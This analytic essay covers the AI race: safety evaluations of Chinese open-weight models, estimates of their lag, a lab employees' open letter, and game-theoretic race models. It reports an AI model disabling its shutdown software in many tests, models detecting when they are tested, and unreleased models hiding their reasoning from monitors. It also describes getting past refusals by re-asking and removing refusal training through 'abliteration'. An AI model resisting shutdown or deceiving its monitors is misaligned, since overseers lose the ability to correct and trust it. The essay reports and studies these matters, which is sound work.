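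GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on whether a request looked criminal. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without any openly criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. Z.ai had reported no results on cyber capability, hijacking or safeguards.

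The biology result helps show whether followers have weaker safeguards only because their models are weaker. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as capable in cyberattack as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, one of the American models whose safeguards it tested. So Z.ai protected a model of roughly similar capability less well, at least in biology, and the fact that it trails the American labs doesn't explain the difference.

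Kimi K3 showed a similar mix of lower capability and weak restraint. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers placed the model in a simulated company network of about 20 machines and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on 20 flaws on average.

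The network had no defenders and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, so these results overstate what any of the models could do to a well-protected company. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure capability. They didn't have to do this for Kimi K3 to attempt the attacks.

CAISI's other reports are less useful for comparing caution, because its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, did not test safeguards against misuse. In the Kimi evaluation, CAISI measured censorship and found the model heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. Censorship shows that a developer can restrain a model when the state requires it, but not whether the model will help with an attack.

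An American agency's verdict on Chinese products also needs to be treated with care. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, the Commerce Secretary announced that it showed American AI "dominates". In August 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked the department to explain reports that the White House had ousted two of the centre's leaders and blocked it from publishing assessments of models. Khanna (2026) had also complained that findings on Chinese models were being withheld. Political control of this kind can skew which results are published, even if every published number is right. The Kimi K3 figures are more credible because the British institute took part in that assessment.

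Fangcun, a Beijing group that describes itself as independent, put DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations in October 2026. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that it behaved better than earlier V4 models in several, including blackmail scenarios. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That share fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it could behave differently in ordinary use. DeepSeek gave the group no money or special access, which makes the improvement more believable than if the company had reported it itself.

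### What open weights do to safeguards

All the Chinese models in these government tests have open weights. A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use a model, block dangerous requests with a separate filter, ban users and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which people with the weights can often remove using a technique called abliteration. CAISI therefore treats its prompting tests as a lower bound on how easy the models are to misuse.

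The British testers hardly needed such techniques. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and that the testers got past its refusals by asking again a few times. Cost was no obstacle either. One long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

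By October there was evidence of the danger outside simulations. Software makers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before the update reaches users, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out the flaw. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox. They put the cost at roughly $1,000 each in a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

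Openness also has safety benefits. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, and organisations can run it without sending their data to anyone. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies, in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to keep up.

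The important case for claim A is an open-weight developer that takes the lead and keeps publishing its weights. The most capable model in the world would then be among the least protected, whatever its developer intended. But a leader might stop publishing them. Open weights help a company in second place win users, and Alibaba has withheld the weights of some earlier flagship models.

### How many months behind

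Several groups have estimated the distance, but they compare different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models with best closed ones, overall | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Same, cyber only | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Same, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, overall | About 8 months |
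| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models with American ones, overall | 7 months on average |

CAISI's method shows where such numbers come from. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), a curve that turns any number into a probability. The centre fits these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then looks up when American models first reached the follower's level. On its scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a given task. CAISI (2026) gave V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

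The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected and about eight months behind on CAISI's set, which includes non-public tests. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. Converting scores into months adds uncertainty. Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points on its own index and converted that to four months, but it also compared those eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

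The groups also disagree on whether followers are catching up. AISI measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its 2026 figure is an improvement for open models. It adds that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in April 2026, which followers may not match as quickly. CAISI finds that Chinese models are falling further behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that Artificial Analysis, which is not government-backed, shows a roughly constant gap. Epoch AI's estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models have ranged from four to fourteen months since 2023, so a single measurement is little evidence of the trend.

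All five estimates concern open or Chinese models and leave out the newest models from Meta and xAI, which may well be closer to the leaders. They also cover only models that testers can use, so they miss any that the leaders have built but not released. With those caveats, a lag of four to eight months means the three leaders could all pause for six weeks and stay ahead of the open models. If they paused for a year and followers kept their present pace, the whole lead would be gone.

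Followers might not keep advancing at the same pace if the leaders paused. A company six months behind has shown only that it can match what others have already done, with their results to guide it. American officials also accuse Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, for instance by training on their answers, which China denies. If the accusation is true, a pause by the leaders would slow these followers too.

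In Washington, fear of losing the lead over China may matter more than the lead's measured size. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people there how far ahead the US would need to be to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies on offer implied that a larger lead was always better. Qian thinks people are more anxious because they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. If no lead is ever enough, better estimates of its size will not make anyone willing to use it to slow down.

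### What present followers cannot show

No follower has yet had to decide what to do with the most dangerous model in existence. Taking the lead could make a company more careful, because it would meet each new danger first, without another company's release to show that a capability is tolerable, and governments would watch it more closely. The progress at Z.ai and DeepSeek shows that followers' habits can change. But their improvements have mostly been in how their models behave. Withholding a model when that means giving up first place is a different kind of decision, and Meta's delay is the closest any of them has come to it.

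Newcomers need not resemble these companies. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. It said that its only product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. Like OpenAI and Anthropic before it, the company is a counterexample to the idea that each new entrant cares less about safety than the last. But it is weak evidence of caution, because outsiders cannot test the systems of a company that releases nothing, and it can put off the conflict between safety and revenue only while its investors are patient. By the end of 2025, parts of its original plan were under strain. Its first chief executive, Daniel Gross, had left for Meta, and Sutskever had said in an interview that he now saw more value in releasing powerful systems gradually.

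A state project could differ even more. It would have no customers or shareholders to satisfy, which removes some of the pressure to hurry, but it could work in secret and treat a rival state's progress as a military threat. It might also define safety differently. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on the dangers of AI, which the Associated Press summarised. He shared Western officials' worries about cyberattacks and data leaks, but he was also worried that hostile forces would use the technology against China's political system and ideology. A project run by such a ministry could be extremely cautious about what its model says to Chinese citizens and still take large risks with the harm the model could do to people elsewhere.

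## What lab employees and executives say about risk

Outsiders can't watch a lab's staff decide what to do with a dangerous new model, but many staff have said publicly how worried they are. These statements are evidence about attitudes, and they support claim A only if worried people are more common at the leading companies and can influence what those companies do.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

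On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing that research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or ask anything of their employers. In their view, "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

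The list of signatories grew quickly. On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy with 1,134 signatures in *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter's site later showed 1,171. By the next day the number had reached 1,224, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

Many of the signatories were senior. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of the newer lab Thinking Machines.

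Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduces his figures. Meta's count in this table comes from akrolsmir's slightly shorter list.

| Company | Signatures | Headcount | Share | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Supported the letter |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Supported the letter |
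| Google | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% | General statement on safety |
| Meta | 62 | – | – | Declined to comment |

LinkedIn is a rough guide to headcount. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to its share-sale filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is fewer than LinkedIn showed two months earlier, although the company was growing. Using the filing's figure, 10.3% of staff signed (546 of 5,300). Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that technical employees make up 56% of Anthropic's workforce, so at most about a fifth of the technical staff signed. Google's share is too high because its signatories include people who work outside DeepMind.

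The three companies come in the same order as in the AI Safety Index, which gives some support to the idea that Anthropic's staff worry most. But the letter was easier to sign at a company whose chief executive had signed it. People who didn't sign may have been just as worried but distrusted government or never saw the letter. The share of Anthropic staff who are worried could be anywhere from a tenth to nearly all. Nearly a quarter of the people on akrolsmir's list (267 of 1,134) signed anonymously.

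The signatories also held quite different views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the reservations that some of them published alongside their names. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to slow the race "to survive". Both agree that governments should have a way to slow AI development.

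The letter was not a staff revolt either, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### Staff who went further

Jacob Coxon signed the letter as an Anthropic employee and resigned six weeks later. He had spent three years on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He told Axios that he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving, because they would have become his only after six months (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). That makes his sincerity easier to believe than other signatories', though he still holds shares in OpenAI.

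Coxon has worked at two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic understood this well, he said, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would behave responsibly.

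If Coxon is right, people at Anthropic accept claim A and treat it as a reason to hurry. Becoming more aware of the danger would then not make them more cautious, because they would also worry more about a rival building AI. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. That fear is a forecast of claim B, and he was at Anthropic too briefly to observe a trend.

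Two of his colleagues supported part of his account but did not resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising advanced models, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports both statements, along with critics' reply that such warnings raise the companies' valuations and invite regulation that favours incumbents.

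The first half of that reply fits poorly with what Anthropic told investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company's share filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. If fear of extinction helped sell shares, we would expect more of it in the document written to sell them. The second half is harder to dismiss, since a leader can believe in the danger and still profit from rules that keep every company in its current position.

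By November some employees wanted more than a way to slow down later. In the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites sources who said that unreleased models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

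Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, all unnamed, and doesn't say how many were employees. Even if all of them were, they would be around 0.2% of the two companies' combined staff. They may well have described their colleagues' views accurately, but people who talk to reporters are probably more alarmed than average. We can be fairly confident that there is a serious internal argument, but much less confident about how many people are on each side.

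Mills's sources also disagree with Marks. Several employees told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Marks may have had senior researchers in mind rather than executives. Or executives may be as frightened as he says but believe they must continue, which would look much the same to the people below them.

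Some employees favour keeping the most powerful models inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that this "doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins during training. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down even if doing so hurt the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

### Executives at the leaders and at their followers

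The heads of all three leading companies have called for some outside control over the pace or standards of AI development. Amodei signed the letter. Altman said on a podcast the day it appeared that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Gold (2026) adds in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had recently proposed an international standards body.

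According to Gold, Elon Musk also endorsed that proposal, yet his company, xAI, has an F in the Safety Index. When Mowshowitz went through the letter's signatories, xAI was the only developer he found conspicuously missing. We evidently can't infer much about a company's own safety work from its leader's support for international standards.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said publicly that he sees no need for a joint slowdown, while its chief scientist, Zhao, signed the letter and added a comment warning of "unprecedented social and safety risks". Zuckerberg's view is the better guide to what Meta will do, because he runs the company. But Zhao's comment shows that senior people at a follower lab can be seriously concerned too.

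Mistral's leaders have played down catastrophic risk, as the Safety Index reviewers complained. The views of people at Chinese companies are harder to judge. Z.ai defers to its government, but that isn't evidence of what its researchers believe. Staff in Beijing also had little reason to sign a petition to Washington, so we can't take their absence from it as a lack of concern.

Executives at the leaders therefore talk about catastrophe more than most of their rivals do, which fits claim A. It also fits their commercial interests, because a joint slowdown would tend to preserve the current ranking, which suits Anthropic and OpenAI better than Meta or Mistral. Statements against the speaker's interest are the most informative. Schulman and Zhao both signed, although they work for companies that might be stuck behind the leaders if everyone slowed down. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing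 the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

### Do the most worried people leave?

These statements can be read in two opposite ways. They could mean that concern at the leading labs is real and unusually common, or that the most worried people eventually leave, making the labs less cautious over time.

OpenAI's history gives some support to the second reading. The company lost the safety researchers who founded Anthropic, and later Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling superhuman AI. When he left in May 2024, he accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety. Researchers at several labs have resigned with public warnings, but most of the criticism was aimed at OpenAI and very little at Anthropic before Coxon left, according to Fortune (2026).

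Many of these people stayed in the field, however. Leike joined Anthropic and signed the 2026 letter as an employee there. When worried staff move from OpenAI to Anthropic, they take their concern from one leading lab to another. Claim B could then be true of OpenAI while Anthropic grew more cautious, and it would matter a great deal which lab was ahead.

Hiring probably changes a lab's attitudes faster than resignations do. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, as Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports. More than 80% of its staff had therefore joined within 21 months, even if nobody left. Let s be the share of early employees who remain, and let w be the fraction of each group that is seriously worried. The fraction for the whole company is

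w(company) = s × w(early) + (1 − s) × w(new).

Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of a lab's early employees are worried about risk but only 40% of its newer ones are. If early employees make up 20% of the staff, 48% of the whole company is worried. Hiring less worried people would have lowered the figure by 32 points, from 80%. If every early employee then resigned, it would fall only 8 points further, to 40%.

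Anthropic's newer staff may be less worried about AI than its early recruits, though nobody has shown this. The early recruits joined a small company founded on fear of AI, which had become one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world by the time later ones arrived. Financial Express reports that the technical share of the workforce fell from 61% to 56% in a year as sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. Marks's remark about seniority would fit this pattern if senior staff are mostly early recruits.

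The average employee's view of risk may not matter much if the early employees keep control. Mowshowitz concludes from the share filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share. In that case, the arrival of less worried employees would change the company's decisions slowly, at least until the founders leave. But he also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't pace itself unless the rest of the industry does too, even with worried founders in charge. The company's six-week delay a month later suggests that it may make exceptions.

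A third explanation for worry at the leading labs is that people become worried by working with the most capable models. Coxon said that models recognising that they were being tested had become "a daily fact" of the job. If exposure is the main cause, the leaders' concern comes largely from their position, and a follower's staff would grow more worried as their own models caught up. Replacing one leader with another would then reduce caution less than claim A implies.

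A good survey could separate these explanations. Every year, it would put the same questions to random samples of staff at leading labs and followers, as well as to university researchers and the public. It would also record when each employee joined and question employees as they left. If those who left were more worried than colleagues who had joined at the same time, resignations would be lowering the level of concern at the lab. If each year's recruits were less worried than the last, the cause would be hiring. If the same people grew more worried after they started using unreleased models, exposure to those models would be a large part of the cause. Anthropic could survey its own staff fairly easily, since it already surveyed employees for the study of its changing workforce that Financial Express describes.

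The letter allows an easier test. On akrolsmir's list, 867 people signed by name. In July 2027 anyone could check what share of them still work for the same company, and compare it with the share among colleagues who joined at the same time in similar jobs but didn't sign. Starting dates matter because early employees may be more worried and also, after Anthropic's sale of shares, rich enough to stop working.

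## Formal models of how competition wears down caution

People who fear AI can still run a company that takes large risks, if they believe a rival would take larger ones. Economists and AI researchers have built simple mathematical models of this situation. Most of the numbers in them are invented, so they can't be used to predict how much caution a real company will lose. But they show when competition would force a careful leader to cut corners and when it wouldn't.

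### A leader and a follower

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report published in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety always slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

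A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the first team's "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s. The follower can then do one of two things:

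- Stay behind. The leader succeeds with probability s, so the follower can expect s(1 − e).
- Overtake. The follower has to make up the gap, so it must set its own safety just below s − D. It then wins and can expect almost s − D.

Overtaking is tempting when

s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

When the leader wins, its expected payoff equals s, so it chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in first place. That level is D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With more than two teams, D is the gap between the top two.

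When e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The follower's expected payoff is 0.1 whether it stays behind or overtakes, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.3, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.15 from staying behind and almost 0.2 from overtaking, so it would overtake. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8, which cuts the chance of disaster to 20%, and with a lead of 0.5 or more it can be completely safe.

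The leader's own values don't affect this calculation. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the e in D/e comes only from the follower's choice. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) calculated the follower's safety level in the same situation as (1 − e) × D/e, or 0.1 when the lead is 0.1. A leader that cared only about avoiding disaster, and would be delighted to see its rival succeed, would still choose a safety level of 0.2, as a selfish leader would. If it went higher, the follower would win with a safety level of 0.1, which is worse for everyone. Jacob Coxon described much the same reasoning at Anthropic.

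That reasoning treats the follower's safety as fixed. If the leader could instead publicly bind itself to complete safety before the follower chose, the follower could win with a safety level just below 0.9 and would have no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster would drop from 80% to about 10%. The leader would lose the race but still be better off, with an expected value of about 0.45 instead of 0.2, because at e = 0.5 it values a rival's success at half its own.

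Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their rules. With a lead of 0.4, the same commitment would make the outcome less safe, because the follower would win with a safety level of 0.6 when the leader could have won with 0.8. At e = 0.5, giving up first place makes the outcome safer whenever the lead is less than a third. So the case for keeping the lead is weakest when the race is close and the leader has to give up the most safety to stay in front.

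The follower must believe the commitment, however, and must fear disaster enough to take more care when competitive pressure eases. Claim A is therefore important here, but the outcome depends on whether the follower would respond to the leader's restraint, and the follower's current safety record is only indirect evidence of that.

D measures the lead as a fraction of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If a company is six months ahead and dropping all its safety work would save a year, D is 0.5, and at e = 0.5 the company can take every precaution. If dropping the work would save five years, D is 0.1 and the company can take very few. Open models trail the leaders by four to eight months, but we can't tell from that how careful the leaders can be unless we also know how much time their caution takes.

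### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also let chance decide each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that capability counts for more and cutting corners for less. They compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1 and e = 0.5:

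| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every row. When n teams know nothing about capabilities, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut only does harm if the team wins, which happens less often in a larger field, so the expected harm from the cut is smaller. When everyone's capability is public, a larger field makes it more likely that the second-place team is close behind the leader. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams gamble on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

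In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's. Which of the last two is riskier depends on the model's parameters. In the table, teams are safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. With e = 1 and μ = 3, the order reverses, and two teams run a 30% risk when all capabilities are public but a 15% risk when each knows only its own. This is because a strong team has less room for caution if it knows that a rival is nearly as strong.

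If this model is right, public benchmarks could make a close race worse. But each team in the model chooses once and can't react to what it later learns, so the model leaves out the main reason rivals might want to watch each other.

### Luck, time and money

In the original model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who were writing about states racing to build military technology, made the outcome partly a matter of luck. In their version, a team that leads by k points of score wins with probability

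1 / (1 + exp(−m × k)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the team in front wins about 52% of the time if m = 1, and 88% of the time if m = 20. If luck dominates, a team gains little by dropping precautions, so both stay careful. Risk is usually higher in decisive races, and public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high.

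Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rises as researchers learn how to turn effort into results. They point to the atomic bomb. American, German and Soviet physicists published important results on fission while nobody knew whether a bomb was feasible, but American scientists began to hide theirs around 1940, as success seemed closer. If AI research is becoming more predictable in the same way, claim B could come true without any company changing its values.

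The time left in the race matters too. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds in which firms copy whichever strategies earn the most. A careless firm moves s times as fast as a careful one but runs a risk p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. When the prize is large and near, two thresholds matter.

Two careful firms split the prize, and so do two careless ones. The careless pair finish s times sooner, so they earn s times as much per round unless a setback strikes, which happens with probability p. Both firms are therefore better off being careful if s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. But when a careful firm meets a careless one, the careless firm takes the whole prize. Ignoring speed and setbacks, a careful firm that faces one rival of each kind wins half a prize in total, while a careless firm wins one and a half, three times as much. Carefulness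 therefore spreads only if 3s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If careless firms are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between those thresholds, both firms would do better if both were careful, but carelessness takes over. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that carelessness benefits everybody and regulation would do harm. But they measure welfare by the firms' average earnings, so outsiders who bear part of the danger could reasonably disagree.

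Careful strategies do much better in a long race, because what firms earn along the way then matters more than who finishes first. In an example with a 60% risk of a setback, careless strategies dominate when the race is short and largely disappear when it is long. Caution might therefore fall as companies begin to believe the race is nearly over, and many staff at the leading labs now say that automated AI research could be close.

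More money need not have the same effect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a threshold. Their university's summary (UChicago Harris, 2026) says extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers then have enough for both speed and safety. Claim B treats growing investment as a threat to caution, which in this model holds mainly when investment brings in more competitors or the field is already crowded.

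Once there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Each would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can, even if their warnings are sincere.

### If one company slows down

The models above differ most on what rivals do when a leader slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing in safety, its competitors should slow down too.

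Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a weaker response. In the model, three labs race through the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Racing takes them 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the labs as a group, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

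Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose a strength of competition that would make the labs race at the assumed speed. These figures therefore aren't evidence that the real risk is high or that real labs will race. But the model does illustrate how two causes of racing combine. Each lab counts only its own share of the damage its speed may do, and each gains by beating the others to the prize. In the baseline scenario, removing the contest for the prize alone closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That share is smaller if each lab is first made to count all the damage, and it averages 65% over the two orders.

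*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger while the most capable model stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any moment, and it generally becomes more likely the further ahead the model gets.

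If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, permanent racing is not stable, because the leader gains from slowing for a while even if its rival never does. At levels in between, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one worked example, a leader that slows down against a rival that will always race earns 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing. If the rival will stop racing once it catches up, the leader does better by slowing.

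The leader can therefore give up its lead and still reach a safe outcome, if it isn't already too far beyond what safety research can handle. Arguments for keeping the lead usually omit this possibility. But if the leader has misjudged its rival, it loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety. Misjudgment is a real risk because a rival that intends to stop can look much like one that doesn't from the outside.

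Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms can hide their internal models until release, one can break an agreement and build a lead before the other notices. Better information makes restraint easier in this model, unlike in that of Armstrong and colleagues, because the firms can respond to what they see. The leading labs can change course from month to month, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to whether they should disclose their unreleased models to one another.

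### Erosion without a race for first place

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company cuts corners without changing its values, so it would become careful again if its lead grew or a rule constrained its rivals. Caution can also disappear in ways that a bigger lead would not reverse.

An industry can become less cautious without any firm changing, because careless firms may outgrow careful ones. Suppose careful firms own 80% of the industry's computing power and double their computing power every year, while the others triple theirs. The careful firms' share falls to 54% after three years and 44% after four. Han and colleagues model a similar shift through imitation. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), volunteers playing a simplified AI race often matched a rival's unsafe move.

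Growth can favour careful firms instead, if customers pay for reliability or if careless firms suffer damaging failures. Anthropic's rapid growth shows that a company can do safety work and still grow quickly. But a firm that runs a 5% risk of global catastrophe every year has a 77% chance of avoiding one for five years. Until a catastrophe happens, the firm looks well run, and others may copy it.

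Investors can also gain control. If a company sells new shares equal to 15% of the enlarged total in each funding round, its original owners hold 52% after four rounds and 44% after five. Special voting shares like those of Anthropic's founders can prevent this loss of control, but investors can still influence the pace of a company that needs their money. Founders who hold every vote but must raise billions next year have to persuade investors that the company will grow, and a long delay makes that harder.

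Whether investors would push for more speed depends partly on what else they own. An investor with equal stakes in two rival labs loses little when one overtakes the other. In the race model, its enmity is close to zero, and it should prefer that both labs slow down. An investor with everything in one lab would lose much more if that lab came second. Either investor would bear at most a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

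The founding staff may also become a minority, and worried employees may then lose influence faster than their share of the staff falls. In the earlier invented example, hiring lowered the worried share from 80% to 48%. If that company let nine randomly chosen employees decide whether to release a model, the chance of a worried majority would fall from 98% to 45%. Real companies don't choose decision-makers by lottery, and founders can keep the important posts for people who share their views. But that protects the company's caution only while those founders stay and don't change their minds.

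These routes weaken a common defence of racing, that a leader should build up its lead now and use it for safety later. The people who make that plan may no longer be in charge when the time comes. The defence is more convincing if the company binds itself in advance, for example by giving an outside body the power to delay a release. But we shouldn't assume that every route is at work. The arithmetic shows only how caution could erode, and nobody has yet measured how much caution the leading labs have lost through each route.

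### Does safety always cost speed?

In the original model, every point of safety takes a point off a team's score. But some real safety work improves the product, such as training a coding agent not to cheat on its tasks. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and co-authors in which investments in safety and in research progress complement each other.

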